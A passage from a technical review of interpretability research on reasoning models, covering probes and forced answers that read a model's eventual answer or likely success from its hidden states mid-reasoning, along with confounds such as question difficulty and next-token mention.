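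The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU. The probes were trained only on MMLU, but poor transfer to GPQA can't account for the pattern, because forced answering involves no training and gives almost the same figures for R1.

The monitor is a weak baseline for testing whether the hidden states add information beyond the text. At the start there is no reasoning to read, and the monitor may not use the question to work out the answer. A capable model that solved the easy questions itself would probably predict R1's letter well too, since two strong models often choose the same answer. The gap therefore shows that the chain of thought had not yet revealed an answer, but not that predicting the answer required access to the hidden states.

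Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on R1's output. Averaged over all positions, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself, probably because larger models recall more of the answers immediately and have less to work out. However, the trend depends on using the best layer for each model. In the model with 14 billion weights, the probes at most layers failed altogether, possibly because their training was unstable.

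### One position or many

A linear probe on R1, given the hidden state of one token from anywhere in the reasoning, predicted the final answer letter correctly 31.85% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The attention probe reached 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, so the probe that reached 87.98% had not simply memorised its training set.

An attention probe can take its measurement from one forward pass because that pass gives a hidden state for every position in the text. The probe draws on the hidden states at all the earlier positions, some of them hundreds of tokens back, rather than measuring the model's state at the moment of the cut. Whoever runs it therefore has to keep those vectors. The newest hidden state alone mostly encodes information about the next word. The linear probes of Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by always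 reading the last token of the prompt, where the model is at the same stage for every question.

A probe that pools across positions may also compute part of the answer itself. If one position contains evidence against option A and another contains evidence for option B, the probe can combine them before the model has done so. Forced answering partly addresses this problem because the model has to combine the information itself, although it gets a few extra forward passes to do so.

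The linear probe may also have been badly trained. Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings on attention probes, then used the same settings for the linear probe. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on the learning rate and a penalty on large weights. With its own settings, the linear probe might have done better than 31.85%, though it would have to improve a lot to match the attention probe's 88%.

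### Second thoughts in the text and in the probe

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and change direction. They do this less often when a probe indicates that they are already sure of the answer, which suggests that these turns are not only a learned habit. Boppana and colleagues had the monitoring model mark every point where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden insight. In 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU, the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout. These responses contained 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

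According to the abstract, such turns occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shifts a great deal, but a rate that falls by about half is a weaker result. Confident responses are also likely to be answers to easy questions, which people would hesitate over less too.

The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues checked whether a turn in the reasoning followed within ten steps of a change of at least 20 points in the probe's top probability. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift. On GPQA they were not, and for GPT-OSS some turns seemed to come before the shift. The results depended on the window and the threshold, so Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable local link between shifts and turns.

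Individual examples look more convincing. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on B. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured B, the correct answer for Python 2. At step 38 the text began discussing the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to the new answer at about the same time.

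### Stopping early

If the answer is readable halfway through, the model could stop there. The probe's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave 90% were right about 90% of the time, so a threshold on its confidence can serve as a stopping rule. *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA "with similar accuracy". Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary on the website of the interpretability company where most of the team works, gives the figures for a single threshold of 95% confidence:

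| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 100.8% amounts to about one extra correct answer among 157 test questions. On MMLU the loss is small but real, so the remaining reasoning was at least partly useful. Goodfire makes the related point that when only accuracy matters, a model may do well to keep checking an answer it is already confident about.

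### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answering to look for the sentence at which an answer becomes stable. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA. After each sentence of a chain of thought they closed the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete the line. With p(i) as the model's confidence in its forced answer after i sentences, the boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

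d(i) = p(i) − p(i−1), and i* = the i for which d(i) is largest

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of the first five sentences. The jumps are 0.02, 0.03, 0.70, 0.03 and 0.02, so the boundary is the third sentence.

This formula finds a boundary in any chain, even one where confidence climbs steadily, so the claim that commitment is sudden needs separate evidence. In 3,119 chains from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. Before that jump, the model often favoured other answers, giving them an average probability of 0.69. Scalena and colleagues call these answers mid-guesses. Chains with a mid-guess were more than twice as long as those without one, and different chains for the same problem tended to favour the same wrong answers along the way.

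Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often crossed it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues found that the difficulty of the question mattered most, but the two studies' samples hardly overlap. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the ones where an answer should be readable earliest.

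To test whether text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the final answer intact in 61% of runs, and changing 20% of those after it left the answer intact in 95%. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the answer stayed intact in 27% and 72% of runs. The earlier text therefore matters much more, but enough errors in the later text still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read the correct working above altered later text, but had nothing else to read when the earlier text was altered.

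Hedging words were a poor guide to the boundary, since sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after it as before. This is in some tension with the finding that turns are rarer in confident responses, but the studies measured turns differently. Scalena and colleagues counted words at the start of sentences, while *Reasoning Theater* used a monitor instructed to mark only real changes of course.

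Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the turning point later. They introduced an error into one step, cut off everything after it and measured how far the margin of the correct answer fell. In three older models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an error did the most damage 70% to 85% of the way through. This estimate is coarse because some chains had only six steps, each 17% of the length. On one logic task, Gemma 2 was right 99% of the time, yet the error raised its margin for the correct answer, so it can hardly have needed the written steps.

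### Finding the boundary with a probe

Locating the boundary by truncation takes a separate forced answer after every sentence, and the model has to finish first. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to do it during generation. It reads the hidden state at the end of each sentence, pools over a window of recent text and sorts the sentence into one of three classes: no guess yet, a mid-guess or the final guess. They trained it on one set of mathematics problems and raised an alarm when it predicted "final guess" twice in a row. On held-out problems from the same set, the results were:

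| Model | Alarm at or after the boundary | Alarm too early | No alarm | Alarm exactly at the boundary | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 48% |

The probe rarely missed a boundary crossing by GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-14B, but it usually detected the crossing late. For Qwen3-14B the median delay was 19%. The probe also worked on the other three sets of problems without retraining, though its early-alarm rate there reached 21% for Qwen3-14B.

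Stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first "final guess" kept 89% of its full accuracy on the mathematics set and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five "final guesses" in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Cutting every chain at the same fixed percentage did worse, so the probe had learned more than how far into a chain boundaries usually fall.

### What a forced answer measures

At any point in the reasoning, an answer's behaviour probability is the share of uninterrupted continuations that end in that answer. The forced answer is what the model writes if someone interrupts it at that point, and it can differ from the answer most continuations reach. For example, a model might answer 37 with 90% confidence if interrupted, even though 80 of 100 uninterrupted continuations would end in 46. The behaviour probability of 37 would then be at most 0.2.

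Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, found many cases in which a reasoning model gave the same answer several times in a row and later changed it. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, generating each chain of reasoning once and forcing an answer every 64 tokens. On one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row but reached the correct answer, 46, when left to continue. In 1,500 chains from one of the models, they looked for the first point at which three successive forced answers agreed. The agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, while the completed chains were right 90.7% of the time.

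Another test compared two wordings of the request for an answer at the same point in the text. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the last third. Two people sorted 134 cases in which the model's answers agreed but were wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only 24.6% of these cases and had not converged on any answer in 56.7%. The format of the question produced the agreement in the rest.

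Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement between successive answers against accuracy and savings targets fixed in advance. No rule met any of the targets. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all of them. The setting chosen for the strictest accuracy target lost 0.33 points of accuracy while saving 28.2% of the tokens. So confidence at a break is some indication of whether the reasoning has finished, and repetition is much less of one. These tests covered only competition mathematics and small models, so they don't overturn the results for R1 on recall questions, but they do make a forced answer weak evidence early in a difficult problem.

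Forced answering has a different weakness late in a chain. Once the model has written "so the total is 46", a forced answer of 46 may show only that the model can copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model reading a completed chain mostly picks up the answer stated in the text and doesn't retrace the steps, but that while the chain was still being written, fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step. Scalena and colleagues did not separate boundaries where the model first writes its answer from earlier boundaries, so some of the sudden jumps may mark the sentence in which the answer appears.

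Forecasting questions fall between recall and mathematics. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained to predict events. The model's forced answer matched the answer it usually gave after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those about the first quarter of 2026. Although the forced answer often differed from the eventual forecast, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training.

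Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tried to define commitment without a probe. At each point they calculated the log-probability that the model gives to a complete phrase for "yes" and to one for "no", and took the difference:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

Qwen3-4B counted as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and did not switch to the other answer before the verdict. On short tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before its answer was visible, in responses where the answer appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens. The measure tracks the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. In a comparison task where the model was right 84% of the time, it also committed early to some of its wrong answers.

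This shows a short lead in responses with a fixed five-line layout. The result depends on the phrases chosen for "yes" and "no", and the definition can only be applied after generation, because nobody can tell during generation whether δ will change again. Adding a vector to the hidden states shifted δ but did not reliably change the answer the model then wrote.

### The next name or the final answer

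In November 2026, Han and colleagues raised an objection specific to answer probes. A model that weighs several options in its chain of thought has to write their names. Just before it writes "B", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "B". If B is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer will succeed at that position even if the model has not yet settled on one.

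They tested this by training the same kind of probe for two targets at the same position. One target, M, was the candidate that the model was about to name. The other, F, was its final answer. The probe was deliberately small. It compared the hidden state x with a vector a(k) for each candidate k,

s(k) = (Ux)·(Va(k))

where U and V here are small matrices that the probe learns, each reducing its input to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. For Qwen3.5-4B this takes only 20,480 weights, which leaves little room for the probe to work out an answer by itself.

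The main task was a set of synthetic puzzles. Each prompt contains several candidates in the same role, and the model has to follow rules to find the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them. Han and colleagues kept only the correct solutions. In each, they took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it had not yet named the right one. M and F always differ at these positions, so a probe can't succeed on one target by tracking the other.

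The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K−1) of the time. The emission gap subtracts each chance level, averaged over puzzles, before comparing:

gap = [accuracy on M − mean of 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy on F − mean of 1/K]

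For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy was 0.966 on the next mention, where chance is 0.234, and 0.221 on the final answer, where chance is 0.186:

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696, with the small difference coming from rounding and from taking medians over three training runs. A probe at this position predicts the wrong candidate that the model is about to write almost perfectly, and the answer it will eventually give hardly better than chance. The results for the other settings were:

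| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction row is weaker evidence. Only 61 solutions met the original conditions, so its figures come from a looser set that includes positions after the model had named the right answer.

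A probe for Qwen3.5-4B's final answer had an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the right answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens afterwards. If a researcher happened to sample only the position just before the answer, the probe would seem to have found a firm decision.

Han and colleagues tested whether their probe was too weak to detect a final answer by adding the correct candidate's vector to the hidden states and retraining the probe. It scored 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without the vector. This shows that the probe could detect a faint signal of the kind they added. The test can't rule out that the model encodes its answer in some other form.

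The puzzles also favoured the objection. At the end of the prompt, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance, so the model had probably not worked it out in advance, and early in the reasoning there may have been no decision to find. The experiment shows that a probe can give a strong reading for a candidate when the model has made no decision, but not that this is true of every strong reading.

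### A case where the final answer wins

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in a setting much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, and the result reversed. They used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU questions, with an attention probe that could pool over the whole text so far. They tested every position in the reasoning where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe's improvement over always guessing the most common letter was 0.230 for the next option mentioned and 0.628 for the final answer.

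Several checks support the conclusion that the probe predicts the model's final answer. The gain was still 0.402 at positions before the text had mentioned any option letter. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. Predicting the most recently mentioned letter gave a gain of only 0.175.

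The final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing, which makes it harder to predict. A guesser who knew the best single letter for each question would score 100% on the final answer but only 57.7% on the next mention. The difference between 0.628 and 0.230 therefore does not measure how much information the hidden states contain about each target.

Nobody knows which change reversed the order, since the model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two settings. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. On the puzzles, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably in either model, so the puzzle half of the comparison produced no usable statistics. They attribute this to the probe rather than to missing information, which seems right because a smaller probe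 had found the information easily.

Their causal tests did not settle the matter either. They tried steering with the probe's direction, first checking whether it could change the answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable. In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's in the same text. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

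Han and colleagues do not treat the small change in the final answer as proof that the next mention and the decision are independent, although the result seems to separate them. A complete hidden state from just before a name will naturally help produce that name, and a model that mentions the wrong candidate once can still follow the rules to the right one. Han and colleagues had also not fixed in advance how large a change in the final answer would count.

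### Which claims survive the objection

The finding that a large model's answer to an easy multiple-choice question can often be read early holds up best against the objection, because the model is usually not about to name an option at the very start of its reasoning. Forced answering gives a similar result without a probe. The paper that raised the objection also reports a gain of 0.402 for Qwen3-8B before any option is mentioned. Results from probes that read the end of the prompt, before the first reasoning token, hold up for the same reason. It is still unproven that the reasoning could not have changed the answer. Testing that would require resampling from the same partial text, which takes a lot of compute for a model of R1's size, and a comparison with another model that simply solves the question.

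Early readability may also be limited to larger models. Han and colleagues probed a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 when it was a quarter of the way through its reasoning on MMLU questions. The probe predicted the final answer letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. It pooled over only 64 tokens, so the low accuracy may be partly due to a weak probe.

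Claims about exactly when a model changes its mind need a control probe that tracks only which option the text will mention next. In the Python example, the probe moved to the new answer just as the text began to argue for it, and the control would have moved at the same point. *Reasoning Theater* does not include this control, so its examples can't show whether the probe detected a change of mind or only the next option to be mentioned.

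The commitment boundary comes from truncating the reasoning, so the objection that a probe may only detect an answer already written in the text doesn't apply to it, though the doubts about forced answers do. That objection is weaker for the probe that finds the boundary, because the probe must tell a confident intermediate guess from the final answer, and the model names an answer in both cases. But after the boundary the text often already contains the final answer, and the probe may be detecting that. Testing the probe only at positions before the answer first appears would show how accurate it is without that cue.

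*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to nine models, multiplying the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step by the output matrix. It counts a model as committed when this gives the correct answer more than 30% probability. On average, this signal agreed with whether the text had stated the answer on 61.9% of steps, and 58.0% of the mismatches came after the signal had stabilised. But the output matrix is meant to predict the next token, so a high probability for the answer may mean only that the model is about to write it.

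The results also vary erratically across model sizes, which is hard to attribute to reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge-intensive reasoning, agreement was 0.895 for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, 0.193 for the 14-billion version and 0.897 for the 32-billion one. Li and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate test, where they replaced the text of steps that seemed to come after the model had committed to an answer. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that those steps contributed little to the answer, whatever the logit lens was detecting.

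*Why2Speak*, which studies when models choose to intervene, has the same gap. It also probed the middle of the reasoning, where the probe did no better than the text-only baseline through the first three quarters and succeeded only at the end. The model may decide late, but a probe that detected an action the model was about to announce would produce the same curve. This ambiguity does not affect the main claim of the parity results, which is that the answer cannot be read early. A signal that appears only just before the answer is written is consistent with that claim.

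Early stopping doesn't need the control, because its success depends on the accuracy of the answers, whatever the probe detects. But a rule that works on recall questions can stop the model before it corrects itself on a mathematics problem. Stopping with the probe for the commitment boundary still lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on logic puzzles by up to 11 points, while saving only 6% of the tokens.

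## Predicting whether a line of reasoning will succeed

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether the final answer will be right, whatever that answer is. The behaviour probability is then the model's success rate on the question. With a reliable forecast, whoever runs the model could decide when to start again or switch to a stronger one. Probes can predict success, sometimes before the model has written a word, but much of what they detect is how hard the question is.

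### Before the first word

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B three kinds of mathematics problem: olympiad questions, Chinese school exercises and multiple-choice algebra. The models reasoned at temperature zero, so randomness put no ceiling on the forecast. The researchers balanced each set so that half the solutions were correct. They then trained a small neural network to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, they trained a classifier on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that saw only the text. The accuracies, where guessing gives 50%, were:

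| Model and problems | BERT, before reasoning | Probe, before reasoning | Probe, after the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |

The probe beat BERT in all six cases, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points, and a stronger text-based model might close that gap.

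In two of the six cases, Llama on olympiad and school problems, seeing the full solution barely improved the forecast. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model may work out the essentials early, but their own follow-up is evidence against this for olympiad problems. When Llama was forced to answer halfway through, its answer matched that of the uninterrupted run in 28 of 100 cases, and with 99% of the text written it matched in 57. A probe that had learned to recognise hard questions would forecast as well at the start as at the end, even while the answer was still changing, because a question's difficulty stays the same.

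### Right and wrong answers within one chain

A chain of thought can contain several answers, some right and some wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains from six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used a second language model to extract the answer from each stretch and mark it right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the stretch.

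The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-weight model on competition problems and 0.67 for an 8-billion-weight model on logic questions. For the smaller model, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems worked nearly as well on another of similar difficulty (0.80 to 0.83), but one trained on grade-school problems reached only 0.56 on logic. The probe's probabilities were mostly well calibrated on the kind of problem it was trained on. Stopping once the model reached an answer the probe rated likely to be correct reduced token use by up to 24% without loss of accuracy.

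The forecast also worked before the answer appeared. In the 8-billion-weight model, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way into a stretch of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. These figures are hard to interpret because most intermediate answers in such data are correct, so always predicting success can also score well. Zhang and colleagues also did not test how well a predictor could do from the question alone.

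### How much of the signal is difficulty

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why that test matters. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9 has an AUC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, even though it uses no information about individual runs and its AUC within either task is 0.5.

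Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

AUC = λ · AUC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUC(between)

where λ is the share of success-and-failure pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare two runs of the same task, and the predictor ties on all of them. It ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly. This gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90. If a study uses one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and its AUC cannot show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

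Bulut then measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success. The predictor for each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one other attempt. It scored 0.873 without using the text of the question or the solution, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on probes.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that a few reasoning tokens are enough to predict success. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and 256 solutions to each problem. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to David's 0.84. Within individual problems, the same probe scored 0.496 on the 22 whose outcomes varied enough to test. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems never averaged above 0.556. The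 little signal that remained came largely from three problems, and in two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

This is strong evidence that one can't predict from an attempt's first tokens whether it will succeed, at least for one small model on mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the results of Zhang and colleagues, who apply their probe at positions where an answer has just appeared. Bulut predicts that their figures would shrink under the same test but did not run it.

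Another experiment did find a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times per token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. It scored 0.758 at predicting whether the answer would be right, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of questions, simple facts about the question plus those probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was in the visible text.

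Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models conceal their errors. After the first reasoning step, their probe scored 0.787 and a word-based classifier scored 0.59. But the classifier saw only the text of that step, while the probe used a hidden state from a pass that had also read the question. The 0.20 gap may therefore be largely due to the probe detecting how difficult the question was. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, but they used finished solutions rather than first steps. The wrong solutions did get higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, on 13 to 24 problems per model.

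*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe scored 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, while a classifier using eleven features of the text scored 0.77. Villuri and colleagues had also found a short list of text features hard to beat. Subhnil and colleagues then resampled from successive points in each wrong solution to see when success had become unreachable. Some solutions never had a chance, some could still have succeeded at every point tested, and some had a chance until one step ruined them. The probe rated 81% of the ruined solutions as probably correct, compared with 47% of those that could still have succeeded, so it did worst where a warning at the right step would have been most useful. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution.

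### What a difficulty signal is good for

Knowing that a question is hard helps in choosing which model should answer it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes at the end of the prompt to send mathematics questions to different models. This matched the accuracy of the best model at up to 70% lower cost. The probes estimated how difficult each question was for a particular model, and these estimates predicted that model's failures better than ratings based on students' results.

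A linear probe predicted success less well when the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. With longer reasoning, more of the computation happens after the probe reads the model's activations. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a non-linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort.

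Early forecasts work better on recall questions. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) built a direction from trivia questions that also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this direction reached only about 0.6 to 0.7 on grade-school mathematics.

Deciding whether to abandon a run in progress requires information about that run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors of agents scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. In their simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

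### An exact probability for the wrong event

The model's own probabilities look like an obvious alternative, since the forward pass computes them exactly. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested what the probability of the first token indicates about the outcome. They forced models to begin their solutions with the highest-ranked first token or with the twentieth, and let them continue normally. On grade-school word problems, the results were:

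| Model | Probability of first-ranked token | Probability of twentieth | Accuracy after first-ranked | Accuracy after twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.0000038 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 0.00000032 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Gemma is about three million times as likely to choose its favourite opening as its twentieth, and succeeds equally often after either. The success rate on a question is a weighted sum:

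q(x) = Σ p(t) · v(x, t), with the sum running over every possible next token t

Here p(t) is the probability of token t, and v(x, t) is the share of rollouts that succeed after it. The forward pass computes every p(t) but no v(x, t). If v is the same for all openings, changing p does not change the overall success rate q. Gemma's 0.995 would be the same even if the model failed every problem. The opening token is usually a word such as "First" or "Let", and the model can solve the problem after any of them. In the yes-or-no experiments, the margin predicted the behaviour because the next token was the answer.

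Training can strengthen a model's preference for certain opening words without making that preference a better predictor of success. The reinforcement learning methods that Kim and No studied give every token of a successful rollout the same credit, including the opening word. A common opening appears in more successful rollouts, so it gains probability.

The token's probability sometimes matters. For Qwen3.6-27B, the unlikely opening raised the failure rate from 3.6% to 9.9%. The base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction training, fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. These are averages over many problems, so an opening could matter a good deal on a particular one.

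### The long-run value of a token

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tried to read v(x, t) from the model's activations. They define a token's long-horizon value as the expected correctness of the final answer when generation continues from the text x with t added. To remove the difficulty of the problem, they subtract the average over the plausible candidates at the same point:

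Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − mean of v(x, t′) over the candidates t′

If three candidates lead to success in 60%, 52% and 50% of rollouts, their mean success rate is 54% and their relative values are +6, −2 and −4 percentage points.

One experiment with Qwen3-1.7B used one point from each of 500 reasoning chains, nearly always among the 5% of points where the next token was least certain. It included every candidate next token with a probability of at least 1% and ran 128 rollouts from each, 347,520 in all. The success rates of the best and worst candidates at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Much of that gap may be noise, since a success rate estimated from 128 rollouts has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. With five candidates that all had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points.

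Linear probes then ranked pairs of candidates whose measured values differed by at least 8 points:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Next-token probability | 0.509 |
| Identity of the token | 0.522 |
| Hidden state | 0.566 |
| Output of one MLP module | 0.587 |

The probes used activations from just after the model had processed the candidate. The two probe scores are the best of many combinations of layer and probe size, so they are slightly inflated. Controls with shuffled labels scored about 0.50, so the signal is probably real but weak. Picking the candidate the probe scored highest gave a success rate 3.2 points below that of the best candidate, compared with 3.6 points below for picking at random.

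Small advantages in choosing tokens can add up over a chain of reasoning. On 100 new problems, Yang and colleagues used a probe to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain points. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%, so part of the gain may not come from the probe.

Attempts to improve accuracy by forecasting whether a whole solution will be correct have mostly failed. Yuan and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of 12 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and got 62% right, compared with 75% for a majority vote. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models pause and ask a question when a probe predicted failure, but this made correct solutions wrong as often as it corrected wrong ones.

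### Moving a thought into another run

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests whether a single hidden state from a chain of thought is useful, regardless of how the chain ends. The experimenters ran each question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to answer directly. They replaced the direct prompt's last hidden state with one from the chain, at the same layer, and called the chain's state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly.

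Averaged over 25 tasks, 17% of states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The direct prompt alone was right 46% and 52% of the time, respectively, so transplants lowered accuracy on average, probably because a mid-chain state mainly encodes the chain's next word. A linear probe could still identify the recovering states from one vector, with average AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Some of these states came from chains that ended in a wrong answer.

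For each question, the experimenters then averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the others, and rotated the direct prompt's last state to point in that direction. This raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, using about a tenth of the tokens of full reasoning, which reached 69% and 77%. But building the direction requires the correct answer, because the answer determines which states count as recovering. When the experimenters instead used one direction for a whole task, averaged over its questions, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than with the direct prompt.

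## Refusal, sycophancy and other choices made while the model thinks

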